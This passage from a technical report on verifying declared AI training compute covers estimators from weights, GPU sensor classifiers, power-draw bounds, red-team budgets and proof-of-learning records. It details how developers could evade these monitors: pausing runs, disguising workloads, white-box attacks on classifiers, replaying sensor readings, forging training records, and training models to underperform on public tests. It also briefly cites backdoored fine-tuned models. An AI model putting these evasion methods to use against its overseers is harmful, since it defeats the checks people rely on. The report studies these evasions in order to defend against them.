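To measure the commitment's effect, Liu ran 11 of the attackers against a comparable scheme in which the company publishes nothing in advance and answers the verifier's questions afterwards. All 11 passed, because the company could use the genuine model for the checks and the cheap one for its customers. With the commitment, all 11 failed at the same thresholds. The attackers were equally capable in both cases, so the difference came from making the company commit to its record before it knew what the verifier would inspect.

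A company can still pass by running the genuine model on every answer to produce an honest record, while sending customers the cheap model's text. On the one graphics processor that Liu measured, this took only 3% less time than serving the genuine model, so the company would have little reason to cheat.

Liu's attackers also had a harder task than the owner in Hurtado's test. To imitate a specific model, they had to match many of its individual features, whereas the owner only had to move two numbers into a normal range. A compute estimator that reduces a model to four estimates is more like Hurtado's test.

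### A reference for training compute

Hurtado and Liu both compare a suspect model with one they trust. Liu's verifier can run the advertised model because it is public, and Hurtado's auditor can usually download the unaltered original. A compute verifier examining a model trained from scratch has no such original, because the model began as random numbers.

The equivalent reference would be a model with the same architecture, data and learning-rate schedule, trained with a known amount of compute. Training one would take as much compute as the declared run. The developer could offer to supply it, but could also misstate how much compute went into it. If a developer who declared 12 trillion tokens had secretly trained both models on 48 trillion, every signature would match and the declaration would appear true.

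A commitment would not solve this on its own. The hash in Liu's scheme proves that the company did not change its record later, but the verifier knows what the record should contain only because it can run the genuine model. If a developer commits to its training records, the verifier does not know what they should contain, because only the developer knows how many tokens it used.

One rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, or about 240 billion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. A verifier checking this limit would often have a reference for comparison. If the starting model is public, the verifier can subtract its weights from those of the finished model and examine only what the later training changed. This removes the effects of the original data and schedule, which are among the worst nuisance variables for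 a model trained from scratch. If the developer names the wrong starting model, a lineage test might find the right one.

The verifier would then have to convert a difference in weights into an amount of compute, and nobody appears to have published a way to do this. The size of the difference alone would not be enough, because unusual data can make a training run look longer than it was. *SilentCall* (2026) compared backdoored fine-tuned models with benign models trained by the same recipe, since all fine-tuning moves the weights. The backdoored models had moved further from the original after the same number of training steps. The comparison also required the auditor to know the suspect's training recipe, which a developer hiding extra compute would have reason to misreport.

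## Estimating and detecting training from GPU signals

In two experiments from 2026, researchers combined several measurements to test for AI training, reported how well the combination worked on honest runs, and then tried to fool it. The measurements came from sensors on working GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation) rather than from a model's weights, so a verifier could use these tests only during training. The experiments are still probably the closest anyone has come to testing a joint estimator of training compute against evasion.

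### Counting operations from energy

Every operation on a chip uses some energy, so a verifier could in principle estimate the number of operations by measuring the energy used. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a post from a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, tested this on one small hobbyist board. The estimates were off by 4.5% on average across 21 training workloads, but nobody was trying to mislead the estimator. The same author later repeated the experiment with such attempts added, on a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre GPU.

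The V100 estimator uses three signals: the GPUs' power draw, the share of time their memory is active, and the amount of data passing over the link between them. Its formula is

FLOP (in trillions) = (E − e_mem · M − e_link · L − P₀ · t) / e_op.

E is the energy used above idle, M and L are the terabytes moved through memory and over the link, and t is the length of the run. e_mem and e_link are the joules needed to move a terabyte by each route, P₀ is a fixed overhead in watts, and e_op is the joules needed for a trillion operations. The formula subtracts the energy that did not go into arithmetic and divides the rest by the energy per operation. In an invented example, a ten-minute run uses 240,000 joules above idle. Memory traffic accounts for 30,000 of them, the link for 6,000 and overhead for 24,000, which leaves 180,000 for arithmetic. At 5 joules per trillion operations, the run used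 3.6×10¹⁶ FLOP.

To set the constants, the author ran 88 workloads and used a software library to count the FLOP of each from the sizes of its matrices. The workloads were small language models of many widths, depths and batch sizes, and all kept both GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. The author then fitted the constants to a random two-thirds of the workloads, tested the estimator on the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

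| Estimator | Median error on held-out workloads |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network on all signals | 10.4% |

The neural network received the three signals, the length of the run, the average power and several ratios between them. One version estimated FLOP directly, and another corrected the power-only formula. Both had the same median error.

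These errors are far smaller than a factor of three, which would be a good result for an estimate from weights. The median error is also well within the EU's 30% margin, although the three-signal formula was off by more than 20% on many individual workloads.

### Misleading the estimator

In the second half of the experiment, the author played a developer who knew roughly how the estimator worked and fully controlled the GPUs but could not tamper with the sensor readings. An evasion was allowed to take at most twice the GPU time of an honest run with the same FLOP.

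Two of the five strategies targeted the program that decides when a training run begins and ends. Pausing the run made the program record it as four separate runs, while slowing it without stopping had no effect. Pausing leaves the total computation roughly unchanged, so a verifier could counter it by adding up everything the GPUs do. The verifier would then need some way to tell training from other work.

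The other strategies tried to distort the estimate itself with unusual model shapes, unusual batch sizes or a limit on the GPUs' power. The power limit caused no more than the ordinary error. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low.

If the estimate falls 41% short, the true compute is 1.7 times the estimate. For the developer who used 2×10²⁵ FLOP and declared 5×10²⁴, the estimate would still be about 1.2×10²⁵, more than twice the declaration and above the EU line. So even at its worst in these tests, the estimator would expose a violation that is barely detectable from the signatures in the weights. This assumes that every GPU has sensors for the whole run and that nobody finds a better evasion. The search for evasions was brief, since one person with little time tried five strategies.

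It is also unknown how much a developer would sacrifice by evading detection. The workloads trained on random tokens for a fixed number of steps, so they could not show whether a model with such an unusual configuration would learn properly. If it would not, the developer could hide the training run but would not get a properly trained model from it.

### Why the most accurate estimator was the easiest to mislead

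The neural network had the lowest error on honest workloads, but its error increased the most under attack, by 36%. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but extra inputs and flexible fits can each produce this pattern.

Adding a signal to a least-squares fit can easily make estimates for new runs worse, even though it can't worsen the fit to the calibration runs. Energy use and memory traffic both grow with the size of a run, so many pairs of constants fit the calibration runs almost equally well, and the choice between them depends on chance variation in about 59 workloads. The formula then gives a poor estimate for a new run with a different balance between the two inputs. This may be why it did better with power alone.

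An evader can also exploit this weakness by adding memory traffic. The formula subtracts energy for memory traffic, so memory has a negative weight, like the less accurate signal in the two-signal example of the best linear estimate. If e_mem is correct, moving an extra terabyte adds as much to E as the formula subtracts, and the estimate doesn't change. If the fitted e_mem is 20 joules per terabyte too high, each extra terabyte lowers the estimate by 4 trillion operations in the example above. The power-only formula doesn't subtract memory energy, so extra traffic can't lower its estimate this way.

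An evader can also exploit a flexible fit. Suppose honest runs with a lot of memory traffic per joule usually perform 20% fewer operations per joule. A neural network can learn to lower its estimate by 20% for such runs, which reduces its error on honest workloads. It will then underestimate the operations of an evader who raises memory traffic per joule but loses less than 20% of the operations. Outside the range of the calibration runs, nothing keeps the network's estimate close to the true value. The simple formula can go wrong there too, but its constants at least represent physical quantities.

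The held-out protocol could not have revealed any of this. The 88 workloads came in families that varied one or two settings at a time, so a random split nearly always left close relatives of each test workload in the calibration set. The 10.4% therefore measures how well the network interpolates between familiar runs, not how well it handles the unfamiliar runs an evader looks for.

### Five rounds of monitor against evader

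Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, directly tested a classifier against unfamiliar disguises. The classifier detects whether a GPU is training a model, rather than running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI. This is simpler than estimating how many FLOP a run took. A treaty that restricts training but permits inference would need such a test.

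The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's software reports once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. It computes 166 features, such as averages, variability and repeating patterns, from each stretch of up to a minute. One random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that vote, then classifies the work as AI or not, and another classifies it as training or not. The second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power and memory, so an evader can't pass just by matching the levels typical of inference.

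The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. With 30-second stretches, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the stretches without training. A day has 2,880 of these stretches, so a GPU that did no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were evenly spread. A verifier would need to pool many stretches before accusing anyone.

The researchers also looked at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, which is often high in training. This ratio alone was not enough to identify training, because 35% of 286 non-training configurations on one type of GPU fell within the training range. Patterns over time were needed to separate these configurations from training.

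The contest ran for five rounds. In each, the researchers designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. By the end they had 20 families of strategies. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous round's classifier and could study how it worked (a "white-box" attack).

The classifier always caught strategies it had trained on, but the next evader will presumably try a different one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested the classifier on each family of strategies after training it only on honest workloads and the other families. The table gives the share of disguised training that it caught.

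| Round | Evader's approach | Trained on honest workloads only | Trained on this strategy too | This strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
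| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the work across GPUs | 72–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Studying the classifier itself | – | 100% | 43–87% |

Detection of left-out strategies averaged 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Both averages weight every family equally, which suits a static evader who picks a disguise more or less at random. An adaptive evader would pick the best disguise, so the relevant figures are the lowest detection rates, which were 59% for families designed without access to the classifier and 43% for those designed with it.

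Even 43% may overstate how well the classifier detects evasion, because the monitor always moved last. When the white-box evader first attacked the round 4 classifier, detection fell as low as 6% for some disguises. It recovered to between 43% and 87% after the researchers retrained the classifier on the other white-box strategies, but they did not then give the evader the retrained version. A developer who obtained that version could repeat the attack. Nasr and colleagues found the same advantage in moving last when they broke defences of language models.

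Leaving out a strategy is also a weaker test when similar strategies remain in the classifier's training data. Four of the 20 families spread training across several GPUs in similar ways, so the classifier had always trained on three of them when it was tested on the fourth. That probably contributed to the near-perfect detection rates for these four, although the researchers also point to the extra traffic that training creates between GPUs.

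The result depends heavily on what is left out. When Rahman and Tajdari left out a whole type of GPU instead of a strategy, accuracy stayed above 99%. A verifier who had tested only on new hardware would have concluded that the classifier handled unfamiliar cases well. Tests of signatures in weights could use the same design, leaving out one family of alterations each time.

### Hardening and honest work

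Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, repeated the leave-one-strategy-out design with a sensor that the operator does not control, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. A similar pair of random forests used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and other work, with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in their training data.

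They then tried four disguises, which cut the speed of training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, even when its training data left out the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. That disguise scatters brief updates to a small part of the model among a lot of inference. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in current during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. However, the researchers wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, so the 98% does not measure performance against a new one.

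Training a classifier on disguises can also make it more likely to flag honest workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two of the published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all three recordings in which training ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every stretch of honest prompt processing. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of those stretches but completely missed one of the three hidden training runs. A verifier could not have predicted from the original results which of these failures to expect. Kimpson recommends testing classifiers on honest workloads, as well as attacks, that were left out of training.

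Kimpson's own method learns what the declared work looks like, without using examples of evasion, and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches with hidden training under five kinds of disguise, though none of these evaders adapted to the test. The method needs a clean reference recording. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can miss later training and still raise no alarms on declared work. The audit of altered language models has the same false-reference problem, with weights instead of hardware.

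### Energy as a physical constraint

Rahman and Tajdari expect features based on energy to outlast the others, though they call this prediction speculative. By the count behind 6ND, training on a token takes three times as many operations as running the model on it, and so about three times the energy. An evader can spread that energy over time or train less, but can't remove it without giving up the updates to the weights. For this reason, they added cumulative energy to the classifier's features in their third round. If the prediction holds, energy is something like a conserved feature, because the evader needs the computation that uses it.

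A power meter measures energy, not tokens, and training on one token should use about as much energy as running inference on three. An operator could therefore pass off the energy used for training as inference by claiming to have served more customers than it did. The energy needed for one operation also varies.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation this leaves room for. They write a GPU's power as

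P = r · F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the overhead. On an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, since operations on shorter numbers use less energy, and the values being multiplied for nearly 2. The operator controls both.

Suppose that the verifier knows how many operations the declared work needs, and knows its number format. With 16-bit numbers, each operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept any energy total that an honest operator could have produced, so it must allow for 2.19. An operator who runs the declared work at 1.10 can spend the difference on hidden operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each in an 8-bit format. If the declared work takes up a share h of the GPU's capacity,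 the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can be as large as

h · (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26.

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so a larger h provides more cover but less room. The operator does best at h = 0.42, where the formula gives 1.16. In other words, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do in its declared format at full speed. (This can exceed 100% because the GPU works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.)

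That bound assumes every condition favors the operator at once, which may be impossible. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Total energy is therefore a weak constraint on its own. It becomes much stronger if the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it needs. With that measurement and the tightest other restrictions they considered, the bound falls to 5.9%.

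The V100 estimator's author used 16-bit numbers throughout, so this problem did not arise. On the A100, an extra operation used 0.77 picojoules in a 16-bit format and 0.53 in the 8-bit one, when the operator chose the values that took the least energy to multiply. An estimator that assumed the 16-bit energy per operation would miss 31% of the 8-bit operations. These measurements do not show whether a developer could move that much of a real training run to the 8-bit format without harming the model.

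The timing of energy use may be harder to disguise than the total. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, roughly once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and tested it on simulated power readings for a whole data centre. The simulated evader knew how the detector worked and what its alarm threshold was. Of eight evasion strategies, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector over five-minute observations, hiding training in up to 73% of them. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87% of such runs while wrongly flagging one honest run in a thousand.

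In small training experiments, Kimpson and colleagues also found that a model trained with the evader's irregular steps needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. At that rate, a developer who wanted the results of an honest 2×10²⁵ FLOP run would need between 3.9×10²⁵ and 7.3×10²⁵ FLOP. No one has published a comparable figure for evading any of the four signatures in the weights. The compute figures come from small models and the detection rates come from simulated power readings, so both could change in a real data centre.

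### Scale, authorship and trusted sensors

The V100 experiment used two GPUs and Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight at a time, while the largest training runs use many thousands. It is unclear whether greater scale would help those measuring training or those hiding it. Rahman and Tajdari found training harder to hide when it was spread over several GPUs, because the chips must exchange so much data. In the V100 experiment, adding traffic between the GPUs did not improve the estimator. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish labelled sensor data from real training runs, starting with Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 GPUs. Such data would help with honest workloads but would be unlikely to include disguised ones, because volunteers would have no reason to hide their training.

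In both experiments, the same people built the monitor and tried to evade it. The V100 author notes that the evader therefore knew more about the estimator than the rules allowed. That makes the attacks stronger in one way. But people who built a monitor may miss the same weaknesses when they try to evade it, and they have little reason to spend months breaking it. Rahman and Tajdari have invited others to try. Their own disguises all used a standard software library, and they did not test what an evader could do by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips.

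Both experiments also assume that the sensor readings are genuine. The readings reach the verifier through software on the operator's machine. An operator who controls that software could replay readings recorded during permitted work, and retraining the classifier wouldn't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware would have to provide: a sensor-reading mechanism that the operator can't alter, signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where the verifier can trust neither the machine nor its GPU.

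One of Rahman and Tajdari's side experiments suggests that a sensor outside the machine could also help detect disguised workloads. They plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and compared the power at the wall with the power that the GPU reported. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific workloads, but 180 to 230 watts for four of the disguises, because the main processor was working hard to make the GPU's activity look harmless. The GPU's own readings did not show this extra power use.

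## How a verifier should test and read a joint estimate

Chip sensors help only if someone installed them before training began. Without them, a verifier who receives a finished model has to work from its weights, and needs to know how far a determined developer could push the estimate down. Errors measured on models from honest developers don't show this, so the estimator also needs to be tested on models whose developers tried to lower the estimate.

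### Calibration models with known compute

An estimator learns from models whose training compute is known. These models should differ in everything else that changes a signature, including the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser, the data and the use of distillation. If they all share one schedule, the verifier can't tell whether a signature comes from a long run or an unusual schedule.

Public collections of checkpoints could supply part of this. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, and *PolyPythias* (2025) extends it to ten random seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 data mixtures and 14 model sizes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) includes 25 models that combine five sizes with five training lengths. For optimiser settings, the richest source is probably Delphi, a set of runs from the open Marin project. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026)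 describes a Delphi sweep of 3,737 runs, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists Delphi models of up to 9.7 billion parameters and runs of up to 160 billion tokens.

| Collection | What varies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and *PolyPythias* | Size and random seed | Different schedules and total token counts |
| *DataDecide* | Data mixture and size | Different numbers of tokens per parameter (about 100 throughout) |
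| 25 models in *Signal and Noise* | Size, and tokens per parameter from 10 to 200 | Different data mixtures |
| Delphi | Size, batch size, tokens and optimiser settings | Runs near the legal thresholds (the largest used roughly 10²² FLOP) |
| OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360, SmolLM3 | Developer, data and schedule, in runs of a trillion tokens or more | Repeated runs that change one setting at a time |

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose several of the larger models for their closely spaced checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) rejected other models because they lacked early checkpoints. SmolLM3, for instance, has a checkpoint only every 94 billion tokens. Such gaps hardly matter to a verifier who wants to distinguish 12 trillion training tokens from 48 trillion.

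A more serious problem is that most checkpoints are not finished models. Developers saved them while the learning rate was still high, and quantization loss rises sharply once the learning rate falls. An estimator calibrated on these checkpoints would therefore learn the wrong relationship between quantization loss and training compute. Checkpoints from one run also share its data and settings, so the thousands in *PolyPythias* amount to about 50 independent runs. None of these collections seems to vary distillation deliberately.

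Someone would therefore have to train new models. One possible design uses three sizes (0.25, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters), three training lengths (40, 160 and 640 tokens per parameter), four schedules and four data mixtures, each with and without distillation. Training these 288 models would take about 2.1×10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. *Signal and Noise* reports 23,000 GPU-hours for 20 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. At that rate, the collection would take about 400,000 hours on H100s and cost $0.8 million at the $2 an hour that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes. Distillation would slightly more than double the cost if each teacher is seven times the size of its student and has to score all the text.

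Branching can save some of this compute. The runs in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) hold the learning rate constant, then lower it over the last 20% of training, a schedule that matched or beat the best cosine schedule in tuning. With this schedule, several shorter runs can share the early part of one long run, so only the final decays need separate training. For the three lengths above, this cuts the compute by about a fifth. However, the collection also needs runs with cosine schedules, which can't be branched this way because they have no constant phase.

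The verifier must also set some honest models aside to measure the false positive rate. If the test flags none of 59, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 models with no flags. The models must come from separate training runs, ideally with schedules or data mixtures that the estimator has never seen.

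Even a good collection of small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Li and Liu's predictor estimates a run's loss from its configuration and existing records of other runs. On one public collection, its average error was 0.006 nats for models within the range of sizes in its training data and 0.023 nats for larger ones. The error for larger models is greater than the 0.014-nat change in loss from the fourfold understatement in the running example. The predictor was also given the true configuration, which a verifier may not have.

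### Blind tests and a red team with a budget

The people who build an estimator shouldn't know the answers when they test it. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), a study of small image networks, included 12 runs whose settings the analysts could not see. A compute estimator could be tested the same way if another group trained the models and disclosed the token counts only after receiving the estimates.

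Li and Liu went further and froze a forecast on 25 August 2026 for a public run of 535 billion parameters that was still training. A month later they compared the forecast with 14 new measurements. Its average error was 0.022, against 0.058 for the project's own scaling law, and all 14 points fell within its 90% interval. Because the points come from a single run, they are much weaker evidence than 14 separate successes would be. A verifier could likewise publish a frozen estimator and score it on each new model whose compute someone can establish independently.

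Then comes the red team, a group that tries to defeat the estimator. It should be independent of the builders and have the code, the calibration models and the fusion rule. As the repeated failures of image defences showed, it should also attack last, after the builders have finished making changes. Its budget needs three parts:

- **Compute**, as a share of the original training run. For a developer who used 2×10²⁵ FLOP, 2% is about as much as the whole calibration collection would need, distillation included.
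- **Capability** that the altered model may lose, measured on private tests so that a model trained to underperform on public ones gains nothing.
- **Labour**, including the number of AI agents and how long they may search.

The result should be a curve showing the lowest estimate the red team reached at each level of effort. A single robustness figure would not show whether evasion took an afternoon of work or a tenth of the training run's compute.

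The builders can use some attacks to improve the estimator, but they must hold out whole strategies for testing. The strategies might include channel rescaling, checkpoint averaging, and fine-tuning to raise the loss on late-learned tokens. Splitting individual attacks at random would hide the kind of drop in detection that the GPU classifier showed on an unfamiliar disguise.

For the same reason, the verifier should publish the lowest detection rate as well as the average. It should also break down the false positive rate for honest developers by type of model, because an overall rate of 10% could mean 2% for ordinary models and 50% for distilled ones.

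### What to publish and what to withhold

Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. There are good reasons to design a compute estimator the same way, since staff change jobs, states spy on one another, and the research behind the signatures is public. Even a developer who knows only roughly how the test works can build a copy and try evasions on it. If the test is secure only while its design stays secret, one leak would undermine every estimate, and the verifier might never learn of the leak.

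Some tests still work after their methods are published. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a record of training that includes a compressed fingerprint of the weights. They gave a simulated attacker the fingerprinting method and let the attacker optimise against it, but the attacker could not meaningfully change the model's outputs without being detected. Nobody has shown anything similar for the four signatures.

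Withholding the particular questions is different from withholding the method. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, rerun k randomly chosen segments of a training record to see whether the training really happened. If a share s of the record is invented, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the record is invented, checking ten segments gives a 65% chance of finding an invented one, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. The formula is public, but it holds only if the trainer can't learn which segments will be checked until it has committed to the entire record. If the verifier reveals its choices during training, the trainer can wait for the last one and then invent the rest of the record.

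For an estimator based on weights, the developer would first hand over the model or a cryptographic hash of it. The verifier would then draw the test text at random from a large pool, and also randomly choose the number of bits, the size of the weight groups and the position of the rounding grid. This mostly prevents narrow tuning. If a developer has altered the model's loss on a tenth of the pool, about a tenth of a random draw will be altered text, and the average loss will move only about a tenth as far as it would if all the text were altered. Text written after the handover is even safer, if the verifier also runs its reference models on it.

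Choosing tests at random does little against changes that affect almost every test. Weights in a flat region of the error surface lose little from quantization on almost any grid, and a fine-tuned chat model may predict all web text worse. An evader can also optimise over many simulated draws, as attackers did against randomised image defences. The red team should therefore know everything except the final draw, including the pool and the range of rounding schemes.

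An accused developer needs enough information to contest the result. The method, calibration data, error rates and alarm threshold should be public before any case begins. That also lets honest developers run the test themselves and explain an odd result in advance. The verifier should publish a hash of its test text before it receives the model, so that it can't pick unfavourable passages later. It should choose among those passages with a random process that neither side controls. When the dispute ends, the verifier can reveal everything it used so that both sides or a neutral laboratory can repeat the calculation. It can't use the disclosed text in future tests, so it needs a steady supply of new text.

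### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 developers file declarations and 5% of them are false. Suppose also that the test wrongly flags 10% of honest developers, and detects 80% of violators who don't adapt to it but only 30% of those who do.

| | No adaptation (80% detected) | Adaptation (30% detected) |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Honest developers flagged | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
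| Chance that a flagged developer is a violator | 30% | 14% |
| Chance that an unflagged developer is a violator | 1.2% | 3.9% |

Even when violators don't adapt, most flags are false, because honest developers far outnumber violators. If the verifier tested 30 models a year instead of 1,000, it would get about four flags, and about one would be correct.

If violators do adapt, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of a violation only from 5% to 3.9%. A flag would also be less likely to indicate a real violation if the threat of detection deterred violations. If only 1% of declarations were false, a flag from the 80% test would indicate a 7.5% chance of violation.

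A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the 30% to 77%. Repeating the estimate on the same weights isn't independent, because an unusual data mixture would distort it again, so the verifier needs evidence from another source.

### Why low and high estimates differ

A low estimate can't clear a developer of violations. The developer may have trained for as long as it declared, but it may also have averaged checkpoints, taught the model to underperform or discarded most of its reinforcement learning samples. How often violators get low estimates depends on how they choose to evade the test, and better evasions may exist than the best one a red team has found.

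High estimates are more informative than low ones because a developer hiding compute has no reason to push the estimate up. The verifier can study honest developers to learn how often their models produce high estimates. If a model appears to have used ten times its declared compute, and honest developers' models almost never do, the verifier has good reason to ask why.

A tenfold excess still isn't proof. At Epoch AI's "confident" grade, it is 3.4 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about three times in 10,000 if errors were normally distributed. They probably aren't, because a new training method can lead honest developers to produce a group of outliers, like the small mathematics model from Prignano and colleagues, before anyone recalibrates the estimator.

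### From a flag to a finding

Baker and colleagues write that an inspector with ambiguous evidence can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious activity more closely, use more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, demand that computing clusters shut down while it investigates. They also suggest partial penalties, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

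The verifier would first ask the developer of a flagged model about the learning-rate schedule, the data, any teacher model and any merging of checkpoints. It can then repeat the estimate with fresh text, using reference models that match those answers. If the excess remains, it can ask for intermediate checkpoints, data-loading logs, chip-hours and electricity use. A fine would have to rest on this later evidence, since a 30% chance of guilt cannot justify one.

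Some developers will refuse. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. That is fair only if the law required the developer to keep the records. A developer who never had to save intermediate checkpoints may simply have deleted them.

### Records made during training

Training records could resolve the uncertainty that remains after a verifier examines the weights, because they include direct token counts. The records have to be both correct and complete, the two properties that international nuclear inspectors check in a state's declarations. A developer could accurately describe 12 trillion tokens of training and leave out another 36 trillion.

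Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier restarts training from some of the checkpoints and checks whether it reaches the next ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a forger could alter data points so that training on them led to whatever weights the forger wanted, with much less work than an honest proof takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found forgeries that took less work still and succeeded across different versions of the check. They concluded that a provably secure version would require solving open problems in learning theory.

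*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to make forgery harder. The trainer must commit in advance to a random seed that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents a developer who is hiding compute from presenting a model already trained on 36 trillion tokens as a random starting point. The verifier also tests how well the model remembers each passage, since memory should peak at the checkpoint just after the model trains on it. If the declared data shows no such peak at the right checkpoint, the model probably didn't train on it then. These checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning and can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

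The memory test is better at detecting declared data that the model never saw than undeclared data that it was trained on. Liu and Sharma report that the test can't reliably detect added data, which is how undeclared compute would appear. Rerunning a segment of the training would reveal any data added there, but a violator could put all the extra training into one segment. If the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing that one. The verifier should therefore also look for abnormally large changes in the weights between checkpoints, which is one of Choi and colleagues' checks.

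Deciding how closely a rerun must match is also difficult, because chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared this noise with the errors left by forgers who swap one batch of data for another. The forgeries' errors were often orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier can catch them by setting the tolerance near the noise. In SciCheck's image networks, however, the tolerance sometimes had to be as large as 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One run with a partly invented segment passed because the tolerance was so loose.

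SciCheck also shows why rerunning is necessary, since its statistical detectors could hardly tell invented training statistics from real ones (AUROC of at most 0.56). The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation of retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model. Rerunning the chosen segments took under 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models of at most 500,000 parameters and no adaptive forgers. Their protocol is also meant to catch trainers who claim training that never happened, while enforcing a compute limit requires catching trainers who hide training. As described, it doesn't require the segments to join into one run that ends at the submitted model, so a trainer could record a short run and submit the product of a long one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that matching each segment's end to the next one's start would close this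 loophole.

Training Witnesses records every update in a chain of entries. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after, a hash of the data and a signature that depends on the previous entry. The system reruns a random 1% of updates during training. If it selects each update independently, 300 false updates would all escape detection only 5% of the time, though a single one would usually escape. On a model of 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier who trusts the chain can add up the tokens in its entries. That trust depends on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't imitate or alter this program, but a state trying to evade a treaty would put considerable effort into doing so.

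Shavit's proposal puts the recording in the chips. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a hash of the weights in memory, and the developer would later have to produce a training record that explains each one. Undeclared training would leave snapshots that no declared record matches. Inspectors would need to examine only some of the chips. Suppose the world has 10 million, each capable of 3×10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts a month uses about 1,270 of them. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, each one in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A randomly chosen chip would therefore expose the run with probability

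(1,270 / 10,000,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.00012.

Inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month to have a 90% chance of success. Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The plan doesn't cover chips already sold without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find those chips.

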